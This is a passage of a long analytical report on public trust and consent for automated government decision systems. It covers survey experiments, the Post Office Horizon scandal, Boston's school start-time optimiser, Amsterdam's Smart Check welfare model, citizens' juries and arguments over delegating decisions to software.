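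The AI versions differ only in the added paragraph, so the comparison between them is the most relevant to excess trust. People who read only about the benefits scored about one point higher on trust than people who also read about a risk. The benefits version did not rule out any of the risks, so its readers were trusting a system that might have had all of them. Real announcements of new systems tend to resemble the benefits version.

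The comparison with human officials is less fair. The human versions include slow work, careless mistakes and inconsistent decisions, and the bail version adds bias and fatigue. But none describes an office that has lost its expertise, blocks appeals or cannot explain its decisions. We therefore cannot tell from the study whether people object to AI or to unaccountable government of any kind. A fairer test would include a tax office whose experienced auditors have all retired and whose remaining staff leave objections unread for a year.

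The rise in trust has a similar weakness, because respondents compared slow officials with fast software. One of the two trust questions was whether the government could make "quick and good decisions", which partly repeats what respondents had just read in the AI versions. Similarly, one question about control mentioned "anonymous forces", and the contestability version for tax described an "anonymous machine" making the important decisions.

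The results were also weaker for welfare than the paper's summary suggests. For welfare alone, trust did not fall significantly below trust in human officials in either the dependency or the contestability version. But the benefits of automation raised trust more for welfare than for tax or bail, perhaps because people cared more about getting urgent payments in days instead of weeks.

A separate pre-test with 301 people confirmed that the descriptions conveyed the intended risks. Those who read about dependency, for example, agreed much more strongly that the government could no longer function effectively without AI. But reading a paragraph is very different from living with a system for ten years, so the experiment does not show that success leads to failure over time. The study is still a working paper from May 2025, and the University of Bamberg's list of Jungherr's publications, *Neueste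 Publikationen*, includes no journal version.

### Whether reassurance works

A government that has read these results may want to tell people about its safeguards. Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest tested this approach in two survey experiments in Belgium, reported in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*. All respondents read that the federal government was using AI to spot damaged roads, select tax returns for inspection and follow crowds at events through their mobile phones. They also read that independent experts had raised questions about privacy and data security.

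The researchers then gave extra information to some respondents, chosen at random. In the first experiment, this information could include promises that independent lawyers would supervise the projects, that every decision would be fully explainable and that the government would not use AI to pursue citizens' minor mistakes. In the second, it could include promises that civil servants who understood AI would thoroughly evaluate the results before any final decision, and that staff would check each project for discrimination.

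These promises made little difference to trust or support. People's existing attitudes predicted both far better, and those who worried about privacy or had experienced discrimination were less trusting regardless of what they read. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports the same conclusion, citing the version that Kleizen and colleagues published in 2023.

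Promises of human involvement have worked better in some other experiments. Naomi Aoki reported in 2021 that people in Japan trusted AI-drafted nursing-care plans more when she assured them that humans were still involved in the decisions. In Finland, *Algorithmic governance* surveyed 842 senior officials and 3,245 citizens about child protection services and found that both transparency and human discretion made decisions seem more legitimate. British respondents choosing a permit system, by contrast, gave little weight to an official's involvement. Perhaps people value human involvement more in decisions about somebody's care or family than in those about potholes or parking, but none of these experiments compared the two directly.

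Respondents in all of these studies were reacting to a description of a safeguard. A ministry can print the same description whether its civil servants have an hour for each case or two minutes. If the description raises trust, it does so whether the safeguard is good or bad, and if it doesn't, a ministry with a good safeguard gains little trust by describing it. Kleizen and colleagues conclude that ethical guidelines may be more useful for preventing scandals over the long run than for winning people over quickly.

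The Belgian experiments also suggest that empty reassurance is not a major cause of excess trust among the general public. It may do more harm among the councillors and managers responsible for questioning a system, if they stop once they see that it has an ethics policy and a human reviewer. The experiments tested citizens, so they do not rule this out.

Explanations can create the same problem. Aoki and colleagues asked people to imagine that a public authority's algorithm had rejected their company's grant application or selected the company for a tax inspection. According to the University of Tokyo, offering some kind of explanation improved participants' attitudes to the decision, although the detailed results were not robust. An explanation that helps people spot mistakes makes the authority more accountable, but if it merely makes them feel better about a wrong refusal, they are less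 likely to challenge it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, studied who people want to account for an automated decision, and to whom. They asked 978 people in China to imagine they would soon receive a welfare payment that an AI system would calculate and staff would confirm. The researchers varied whether the AI itself, its developers or the officials operating it had to answer for the system, and whether they answered to political leaders, experts or citizens.

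People trusted the arrangement most when officials were accountable and least when the AI was. They also preferred accountability to citizens over accountability to political leaders or experts. These differences were small, at most about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, possibly because nothing had gone wrong in the scenario.

The preference for citizens over experts surprised the researchers, who had expected people to value technical knowledge. They suggest that Chinese respondents may see experts as close to the government. They also doubt that citizens could oversee the software in practice, because citizens lack channels for taking part and may not understand the technology. A citizens' panel with no access to the software might therefore win more trust than an expert audit that could find its faults.

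Many people also fail to take in such arrangements. The researchers recruited 1,672 people and excluded 578 for failing a check that asked who answered to whom in the story they had just read. Some were no doubt hurrying through a paid survey, but the public is unlikely to read a government web page about oversight any more carefully.

### The Post Office and its computer evidence

In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches across the United Kingdom. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Faults in the software could produce shortfalls that did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon.

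The Post Office and the courts, not the subpostmasters, trusted Horizon too much. Many subpostmasters noticed the shortfalls and reported them, but could not get anyone to correct the accounts. The Post Office demanded the money, brought most of the prosecutions itself and, with Fujitsu, controlled the information about Horizon's faults. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes the Post Office's failure to disclose known bugs.

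English law made it harder for the subpostmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer-produced document in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law, recommended repealing the section in 1997. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office had wanted the change. Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

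A defendant can rebut the presumption that a computer was operating correctly, but she is unlikely to have the evidence she needs. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that subpostmasters had to explain what was wrong with Horizon when all they could see was the shortfall. The Post Office could get the system's records through Fujitsu, but it had no matching duty to disclose what might make them unreliable. The presumption applies in civil cases too, and *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, on the blog Bentham's Gaze, notes that it also matters in disputes over payments.

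The presumption can mislead a court even when the software works properly in nearly every branch. Suppose, again with invented figures, that in one year software creates a false shortfall in 1% of 10,000 branches and the subpostmaster steals money in 0.2%. The software would then be to blame for 100 of the 120 shortfalls, or five in six. A court that presumed the computer was right would start each of these cases with the less likely explanation.

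The presumption was only part of the problem. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the wrongful convictions to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence", and says changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. This is a fair point, since a prosecutor willing to hide known bugs might also have claimed under the old rule that the computer was working properly. The ministry also worries that proving every device reliable would slow trials, including fraud cases with thousands of digital documents.

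Even so, the ministry accepts that changing the rule could help defendants question the evidence and put more of the burden on whoever supplies it. It raises the option of treating text messages and social media posts differently from records that software itself generates. A phone that stores a message has far fewer ways to produce false evidence than an accounting system that calculates how much money is missing.

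A High Court judge found in 2019 that Horizon had contained serious bugs, and Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024. Reform of the legal presumption on computer evidence has been slower. The UK government opened a 12-week consultation, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), in January 2025. In September 2026 its web page still described it only as closed. The presumption was still in force in March 2026, when Lord Beamish called it an "absurdity" in the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). According to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*, the minister Lord Stockwood has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

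In August 2025 it emerged that the courts service for England and Wales had covered up a software bug that caused evidence to disappear, or seem to disappear. When such a bug is concealed, the people who decide whether to trust a computer record may not know that their own records are incomplete.

The Post Office is also still opposing appeals by people convicted while using Capture, a program that preceded Horizon, as Flinders reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*. Its chairman, Nigel Railton, argued in May 2026 that it was unclear how far the prosecutions had relied on Capture and that other evidence might support the convictions. Christopher Hodges, who chairs an independent advisory board on compensation, replied that the Post Office had a "blatant" conflict of interest. Railton's argument could be right about a particular conviction. But the Criminal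 Cases Review Commission, an independent body, had already investigated these cases and referred them to the Court of Appeal, which can consider the arguments for upholding the convictions without the Post Office's help.

### Whether people trust too little

Surveys seem to show too little trust rather than too much. In the OECD survey, each of the six hoped-for results of government AI had the confidence of fewer than half of respondents. A minister could reasonably conclude that the public needs persuading to trust these systems more, and that worrying about excess trust will only make good technology harder to use.

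People can doubt a system and still rely on it without checking. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust from trusting behaviour. Someone may tell a pollster that she has no confidence in government AI, then accept a hospital appointment without asking how the hospital chose it. Her doubts do not help correct the hospital's errors, because she has no information to check and nobody to report a problem to.

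Some of this reliance is forced and should not be called trust. The word better describes the reliance of officials and judges, who often could check a system but choose not to. Surveys of the general public provide little information about how much officials and judges rely on software. In the Horizon case, the subpostmasters' distrust did not help them as long as prosecutors and courts believed the computer's output.

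Distrust can also be misplaced. The Belgian researchers found in interviews that campaign groups tended to judge new government AI projects by past scandals and to pay little attention to each project's own safeguards. A group might oppose well-tested pothole software because a benefits system had treated people badly. One survey respondent wrote that benefits had been withheld from them because a computer had switched a date between them and their mother. That experience is a good reason to distrust the benefits office, but it isn't evidence about the pothole software.

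Refusing a better system also causes harm. Suppose staff make mistakes in 3% of 100,000 cases and software makes them in 1%, and the mistakes are equally serious and equally likely to be corrected. Keeping the staff would cause 2,000 extra mistakes, and people who insisted on a human decision would be relying too much on the human.

O'Neill's aim of well-placed trust can be served whether trust rises or falls. The council with the heating discounts could publish the result of its audit: "We rechecked 1,000 awards, found ten mistakes, and are now reviewing the other 99,000." Some households might trust it less because of the mistakes, and others might trust it more because it had looked for them. Both groups would have better grounds for their opinion than a satisfaction score of 99.7%. But the British experiment suggests that a council that describes its system's faults may lose trust that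 a less candid neighbour keeps, so councils might not publish such figures unless the law requires all of them to.

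## How consent is sought, given and refused

A government can gain trust without asking permission, but consent requires that someone can refuse. Public bodies seek consent for automated systems in six main ways, which differ in who decides, what information those people see and when, and whether the public body must obey a refusal.

| Route | Who decides | What they usually see | When | Does a refusal bind? |
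|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament | A power to use the system, seldom its formula | Before use, sometimes by years | Yes |
| Council vote | Councillors or a governing board | A proposal and its goals | Before use, or after a trial | Yes, if they vote and do not merely hear a report |
| Procurement | Officials | Suppliers' bids and prices | Before the contract | Only if the officials refuse |
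| Consultation | Officials, after hearing whoever replies | A summary of the plan | Often once a plan exists | No |
| Citizens' panel | Officials, after hearing a selected group | Evidence and expert witnesses | At any stage | No, unless officials promise to obey |
| Individual opt-out | Each user | Terms or a spoken explanation | On joining, or at each use | Yes, for that person |

Parliaments have the strongest power to refuse, and the Dutch Senate used it against compulsory smart meters. But a government in a hurry can legislate first and consult the public later. During the Covid-19 pandemic, British authorities collected and shared more health data under emergency legislation, with minimal public consultation. These measures were already in force when three citizens' juries considered them in spring 2021, as Laverty, Jones and colleagues report in *The power and promise of transparency*.

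In the OECD's 2026 survey of 33 member countries, 68% thought voting influences what government does, but only 31% felt that people like them have a say in its decisions. Trust in national government was 47 percentage points higher among people who felt the political system gave them a say than among those who did not. This does not prove that consulting people raises trust, since those who already trust a government may be more likely to believe it listens.

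### Boston's school start times

In 2017 Boston's school district used an optimiser to propose new start times for most of its schools. The district spent more than a tenth of its $1 billion budget on transport, and more per pupil than any other US district. Start times affect that cost because one bus can serve several schools in turn. Two neighbouring schools that need ten buses each require 20 if both start at 8:30, but the same ten can serve both if they start an hour apart.

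Since 1990 most schools had started at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. The district had a policy of rotating these times every five years but never did so. By 2017, 74% of high-school pupils started before 8:00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that teenagers start no earlier than 8:30. Across all ages, 30% of Black pupils started before 8:00, compared with 10% of white pupils, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses*.

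The district held a contest for a better way to plan its buses, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe the method in *From School Buses to Start Times*. The program designs several sets of routes for each school, then picks the combination that needs the fewest buses across the city. It could serve the existing timetable with 530 buses instead of 650. The district took 50 buses off the road in the first year and saved almost $5 million, while the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

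The team then let the start times vary as well. Its optimiser tries to minimise

cost = sum over schools of (penalty for the school's start time) + sum over pairs of schools (penalty for the pair's start times).

A high school might have a large penalty at 7:30 and a small one at 8:30. A pair of schools has a large penalty if it would be hard for one bus to serve both at the proposed times. There are too many possible timetables to check them all, so the program changes the times of one or a few schools, holds the rest fixed and keeps the best result. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement.

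The penalties reflected four goals, which the district drew from a consultation that began in 2016:

- more high-school pupils should start after 8:00;
- fewer elementary-school pupils should finish after 4:00;
- schools with many special-needs pupils should have priority;
- savings on transport should go to classrooms.

The district also wanted the burdens to fall equitably. Each goal had a weight, and the team explored tens of thousands of combinations before the district chose one. The chosen plan would have cut the share of high-school pupils starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. It would have done so largely by giving high schools the later times and elementary schools the earlier ones, which would have required few extra buses.

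The plan was also fairer across racial and ethnic groups. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* reports that about 54% of pupils in each major group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, the hour most families wanted. Under the old timetable, white pupils were the only group more likely to start in that hour than at any other time, and just 39% of them did.

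### The vote and the withdrawal

The consultation reached about 10,000 pupils, relatives and staff through 17 public meetings and other outreach. The district also surveyed families and staff about which school start times they preferred, though response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged pupils. People agreed much more readily on broad goals than on start times, where preferences varied widely even within a school. Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that raising overall satisfaction slightly could require dozens of extra buses.

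In December 2017 the Boston School Committee, which governs the district, voted unanimously that future start times should be chosen to best meet the agreed criteria. The same month, the district published the timetable, to take effect nine months later. About 85% of schools would change their start times, some by two hours or more. Some elementary schools would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30, and parents with children at different schools could face three separate bus schedules.

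More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the timetable. About 80 people testified against it, five city councillors asked for a delay, and parents came to a committee meeting with signs reading "Families over algorithms". The protesters had no formal veto, but the district dropped the timetable before the end of the month. It kept the new bus routes. By the routing program's third year, when Route Fifty described it, the district had still made no sweeping change to start times.

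### Whether Boston rejected fairness or a surprise

One interpretation is that privileged families blocked a fairer plan. The MIT team noticed that most critics at the meeting came from wealthier parts of the city. Joichi Ito, an MIT professor, had co-written an article criticising how the city set the algorithm's priorities. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he recounts having second thoughts after the team showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, although white families made up only about 15% of the public-school population. He came to believe that most people would have preferred the new timetable overall if they had understood its goals.

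The other interpretation is that the district asked families about goals but never showed them the consequences. The Regulatory Review found that the consultation had not effectively explained how pupils' days would change, and that families had no chance to try the model. By O'Neill's reasoning about consent, a parent can agree to "healthier and fairer start times" without agreeing to put a six-year-old on a bus before dawn.

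The evidence supports the second interpretation better. People who cannot leave work are less likely to come to a meeting, and so less likely to appear in a photograph of it. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and a civil-rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, because poorer households would have the most trouble rearranging their days. White pupils as a group stood to gain, since their share of the popular hour would have risen from 39% to about 54%. The plan would have hurt particular families in every group, and those families found out how much only when the plan was almost final.

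Privilege may still explain whose objections the city heard most clearly. Nobody knows whether most families would have accepted the plan if they had been fully informed, because the district never asked a representative group of them about the finished timetable.

The four goals also left out disruption, so two timetables could score the same even if one moved a school by ten minutes and the other by two hours. Limiting changes to 45 minutes a year would have spread a move from 9:30 to 7:15 over three years. It would also have kept many teenagers on early starts for longer, and The Regulatory Review points out that more stability would have meant less equity. Families could have debated this choice if they had seen timetables with and without the limit.

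The district could have asked for a tool that let them do so, but its contest did not require one, so the winning team had no reason to build it. In 2018 the Boston Globe published a simulation in which readers could change the priorities and see the effect on schools, but the district had already dropped the plan.

Refusing the new timetable kept the old one, under which Black pupils were three times as likely as white pupils to start before 8:00. Families had not clearly agreed to the old timetable either. It had lasted because the district ignored its own policy of rotating start times.

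### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam consulted a group that saw the details of Smart Check, its software for deciding which welfare applications to investigate, but went ahead after the group said no. When the city began designing the software in 2019, caseworkers made that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

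The city put extensive safeguards in place. The model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose predictions staff could trace to particular characteristics. It also tested for bias, assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted data-protection officials and the firm Deloitte. The model would not reject anyone. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* sets out a procedure in which one employee checks each flagged application, a second investigates it, and a third decides on the benefit.

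The city still had to decide what counted as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model, converted below to figures per 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

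The model was biased against either Dutch or non-Dutch applicants, depending on the measure. Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to face a needless investigation, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, because needless investigations do harm. That reason is sensible, but the choice was a political judgement, and officials made it without a council vote.

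In late 2021 the developers presented the Smart Check model to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. Members learned what data and variables it used, what the bias tests had found and how it would change caseworkers' jobs. They knew far more about it than Boston's parents had known about their timetable. In March 2022 they advised the city to stop. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data this way was disproportionate.

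The committee could only advise, and the city treated its objection to the whole project as a list of faults to correct. The city removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, then carried on. The elected city council heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, when the pilot was about to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the council was "being informed" and had no vote on the system.

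A trial run without consequences for applicants had already shown that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The developers changed how much each past case counted in training, and the gap almost disappeared. But when the city used the model on real applications in mid-2023, it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

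Lighthouse Reports found that in the pilot the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. One likely cause is that the threshold for flagging was too low. More than half of the past cases used for training had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, reports instead that the model seemed to do better than the old method and made fewer wrong flags, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. In both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination.

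In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project for that reason. The city council agreed in April 2024, after a technical briefing on the results. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The city credits the Participation Council with a "crucial role" on its website. The Participation Council's advice improved the model, but the city stopped because of the pilot's results, 20 months after the Participation Council had told it to. When the city council confirmed the decision to stop, the Participation Council no longer existed. The city had abolished it in January after an evaluation found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision to abolish it does not mention Smart Check, and the city promised a new system of participation.

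As in Boston, stopping did not produce a fair alternative. Applications went back to caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". His complaint is reasonable, but the bias in the old process is a reason to correct that process, and did not oblige the city to adopt a model that had failed its own test. The national register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last edited in September 2025, still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate.

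### Citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation

A citizens' jury is a small group chosen to resemble the population, which hears several days of evidence and then gives a verdict. This avoids some of the problems seen in Boston, because the most outspoken people do not select themselves and everyone has time to learn the details. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 study of two such juries, in Manchester and Coventry. Each jury had 18 members, who met for five days and received £500 each. Expert witnesses argued different positions, and an independent panel checked the materials for bias.

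The 36 jurors chose among three imaginary systems in four situations. The most accurate system gave no explanation, and the system that gave a full one was less accurate than a human expert. The table shows how the jurors voted.

| Situation | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
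| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors who favoured accuracy thought about lives saved and kidneys not wasted. Those who wanted explanations thought people could learn from them and staff could use them to find bias. One group compared a patient offered a kidney to a lottery winner, who needs to know only that she has won. A patient who never gets an offer might feel differently. The kidney scenario was about how accurately software should match organs, whereas the dispute over the British liver scheme was about whose extra years of life the formula counted. A jury could vote for accuracy in the kidney scenario and still want an explanation of the liver formula.

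The two juries heard the same evidence but did not always agree. On job applicants, Manchester's votes split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the middle one. A council that held only one jury could mistake the views of 18 people for the view of the city. The organisers chose jurors to match the population on age, education and other characteristics. But they chose them from 451 people who had answered advertisements, mostly on a job website, so the jurors were not a random sample of residents.

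The juries' verdicts were meant to inform guidance on explaining AI decisions and were not binding. According to the research centre HeRC, jurors discussed their findings with policymakers at a workshop that May.

### Nesta's panels and the right to refuse a tool

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, has used shorter panels to assess particular tools. In 2025 it held 36 workshops with 281 people. Participants learned about a tool, discussed its benefits and risks, and gave their opinions. Nesta summarises the results on a "social readiness" label for officials deciding whether to use the tool. It also publishes the developer's response alongside a fuller report.

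The first tool, Consult, uses a language model to sort responses to government consultations into themes. In Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*, 60% of the 144 participants felt positive about the tool, but only 45% thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Just 27% were satisfied with the existing consultation process, and some doubted that officials would consider the public's views. Faster sorting would not address that doubt, because officials can still ignore a well-organised summary.

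The second tool, Magic Notes, records social workers' meetings and drafts summaries for them to correct. It was more popular than the first. Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* reports that 83% of participants from the general public felt positive about it, as did 75% of those receiving social care. The difference was not statistically significant, but people receiving care raised more concerns about the accuracy of existing handwritten notes and wanted to help check the new ones.

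More than 100 councils were already piloting Magic Notes when the panels met, and some participants reasonably asked why nobody had consulted the public sooner. Horton (2025) reports in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* that more than half of British adults want consultation before public services introduce AI. Nesta itself recommends securing a public mandate before committing to a tool. Once so many councils have trained staff and signed agreements, a panel can improve the conditions of use but is unlikely to stop the tool being used.

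According to Nesta, the developers of both tools accepted all of the participants' recommendations. That is a better record than most consultations have, although developers may find it easy to accept recommendations that leave the product in use. Nesta also found that taking part increased people's trust in public-sector AI. This is welcome if they learned that the safeguards work, but the confidence of 281 people is not a reason for everyone else to be confident, because most of the public did not see the evidence and cannot tell how well the panel examined it.

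Individuals can also refuse the use of Magic Notes, an AI tool that writes social workers' notes. Participants wanted social workers to ask permission every time, explain how the tool uses AI, and have a reliable alternative for anyone who says no. The alternative is as important as asking permission, because a client who refuses may get a rushed visit or a worse record if the social worker's caseload is set on the assumption that software will write the notes. People who need care may also fear that refusing will make them seem difficult. Councils can reduce this pressure by allowing enough time for handwritten notes and checking that people who refuse do not wait longer for help.

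### Accepting a decision after losing

Almost any plan that shares out waiting time, warm rooms or early mornings will leave some people worse off. Political scientists call their willingness to accept such a decision as legitimate "losers' consent". People give it only after the decision, so it cannot authorise a system in advance, but a plan may fail without it.

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether people accept defeat more easily after hearing from others. They recruited 181 American online workers to vote on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage. They randomly assigned some to a 45-minute interview with an AI about their lives and opinions. They also randomly assigned some to explore a chart of other participants, arranged by predicted support for each proposal, with recordings of people describing their experiences. Every participant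 then learned that the decision had gone against them, as the researchers had arranged.

Among people who had not had the interview, the chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect. Their willingness to comply rose by only 0.34, and that result was statistically weak. The chart helped them see why others disagreed but barely changed their own opinions of the proposals.

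The interview made people feel more heard, but it also seemed to make losing harder to accept. Among people who were interviewed, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53). The researchers suggest that these people felt more invested and reacted more negatively to the result. If so, a city that spends a year consulting residents may face more anger when it decides against them, unless it can show what it did with their opinions.

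The chart's effect may be smaller in real life. Nobody's wages depended on the votes, and the comparison group was told little more than the result, so an ordinary written explanation might have achieved some of the same gain.

A more troubling problem is that the outcomes were simulated, and the researchers chose which participants to display so that average support on the chart matched the result they had fixed. The recordings were real, but people came to trust a decision that no majority had made. A public body could do the same by choosing sympathetic stories from residents who gain from its plan. If Boston had let parents hear from teenagers who had to get up at 5:30, it would also have needed to let them hear from families whose youngest children would start school at 7:15, and to have someone independent check the selection.

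### Permission in stages

A public body can seek permission for an automated system in stages or for a limited time. Under staged authorisation, the system starts with few cases and close supervision, and gets more freedom if it does well. Time-limited authorisation ends on a set date unless somebody renews it, so supporters have to win another vote to keep the system, and opponents don't have to get it stopped, as they would if it were permanent.

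Suppose a health service lets software prescribe creams for a minor skin complaint without the patient seeing a doctor. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on a doctor checks a weekly sample.

The number of cases in each stage limits what reviewers can discover. If an error affects a share p of patients, the chance that it occurs at least once among n patients is

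chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

An error that affects one patient in 100 has a 63% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and a 99% chance among the first 500. For an error that affects one in 1,000, the chances are only 10% and 39%. Reviewers are therefore likely to catch common mistakes in the early stages but can easily miss rare ones, or ones that affect a small group. If the software works badly for a group that makes up 5% of patients, the first 100 patients will include only about five people from that group. Reviewers could include more patients from such groups before they relax their checks.

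The city also tested Smart Check in stages, first on past applications, without consequences for applicants, and then on nearly 1,600 live ones. It had decided beforehand that the model must treat groups fairly and choose cases better than staff did. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model. He might have got the extra time if the city had never said what counted as failure, because the developers could always have pointed to something that was improving.

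A city could use the same approach for a service that nobody can opt out of. Councillors might approve signal timings that give pedestrians more weight at 20 junctions for one year. The old timings would then return unless councillors voted to keep the new ones. Before that vote, they would see the average and longest waits for pedestrians, bus passengers and drivers at those junctions and at 20 similar ones that had not changed. They would also need to agree in advance how much extra delay to buses would be too much. Vancouver's trial of Google's signal advice is due to finish at the end of 2027, but that gives residents a real decision only if the city says beforehand which results would lead it to stop using the advice.

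## Arguments over whether delegation needs specific consent

Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether automated decision-making needs specific consent. Specific consent means authorising a particular system, or the weights in it, and not just the public body that runs it. A large city runs many automated systems, and putting each through a one-year trial and a council vote would be a lot of work. The city could skip most of that work if the authority voters gave it at the last election already covered its software.

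### Experts with a mandate

Elected governments delegated decisions to experts long before they had computers. Central banks set interest rates and regulators license medicines, and nobody holds a vote on each decision. Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist who studied European regulators, defended such arrangements in the 1990s. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Voters authorise legislators, and legislators may give a defined task to a specialist agency.
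2. An agency that does not face elections can use its expertise and keep long-term commitments that politicians would be tempted to break.
3. Clear legal aims, published reasons and review by the courts keep the agency answerable.
4. Therefore the agency's decisions can be legitimate even though voters did not approve them one by one.

A traffic department that may lawfully set its lights by hand could say the same about setting them by software.

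Majone, however, thought experts should handle only policies meant to leave everyone better off, and that elected politicians should decide when a policy takes from one group to give to another. By this test, experts should spot broken detectors, but politicians should choose whether traffic signals count vehicles or people, because that choice moves waiting time from one group to another. This applies even if the same engineer does both tasks in the same program.

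Copying an unapproved choice into a program does not make it approved. Engineers could object that they were already making that choice in their old fixed-time plans and that nobody demanded a vote then, but this only means that the problem existed before the software.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue instead, in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, that an organisation that already holds a power legitimately can automate its use without fresh authorisation, unless automation brings in somebody new who makes substantive decisions or changes the power itself. Their example is COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. When courts began to rely on it, its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over pre-trial detention that had belonged to the state. By this test, a city whose own engineers choose the weights can rely on its existing mandate more safely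 than one whose supplier chooses them. The test is hard to apply in borderline cases because almost every supplier makes some choice that affects somebody.

### Ordinary administrative law

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr made a lawyers' version of the case in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). They asked whether American agencies could use machine learning without breaking existing law, and concluded that they generally could:

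1. Congress may delegate a decision if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.
2. A learning algorithm needs a precisely stated objective, which officials choose and can change.
3. Agencies can test how often the algorithm is wrong, and courts can review whether it was reasonable to use it.
4. Therefore a careful agency can use such algorithms under the law as it stands.

Coglianese has also suggested that algorithms might prove to be "more faithful agents of democratic institutions". A clerk can quietly put her own priorities before the legislature's, whereas an algorithm optimises for the objective it has. But in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* he warns that even a responsible automated state could lack human empathy, though he admits that offices staffed by people can also be cold.

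An optimiser is faithful to its formula, but the legislature seldom wrote that formula. England's Traffic Management Act 2004, for example, requires local authorities to keep traffic moving and defines traffic to include pedestrians. It does not set how much a pedestrian's minute counts against a driver's. A local authority could claim to obey the Act with a program that counts the two equally or with one that counts the pedestrian's minute five times as much. A court might well find both lawful, but that would show only that Parliament had left the choice open.

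### Good results

Some philosophers, including Richard Arneson, judge the legitimacy of government by what it achieves. Applied to software, their view gives a simple argument:

1. A way of making decisions is a tool, and the rightful one is whichever gets the best results available.
2. For some tasks, software gets better results than staff or politicians.
3. Therefore software should decide those tasks, whether or not anybody voted for it.

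Stone and Mittelstadt respond that being good at making a decision does not give someone the right to make it. In their example, an excellent investor would manage an impulsive friend's savings better than the friend does, but is not entitled to take them over.

Someone who defends delegation by its results could reply that the savings belong to the friend, whereas a junction belongs to nobody in particular and somebody has to time its lights. That is true, but it doesn't settle who should time them. The argument also has a problem specific to optimisers, because their weights determine which results count as good, so good results cannot justify the choice of weights.

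The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is applying the argument from results on a large scale. In April 2026 its government announced a plan to run half of its services within two years on agentic AI, software that carries out a series of steps on its own. In wording quoted by Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, the AI will be an "executive partner" that "analyzes, decides, executes, and improves in real time". The government gives "people come first" as its guiding principle and will assess ministries on their "speed of adoption" and "mastery of AI".

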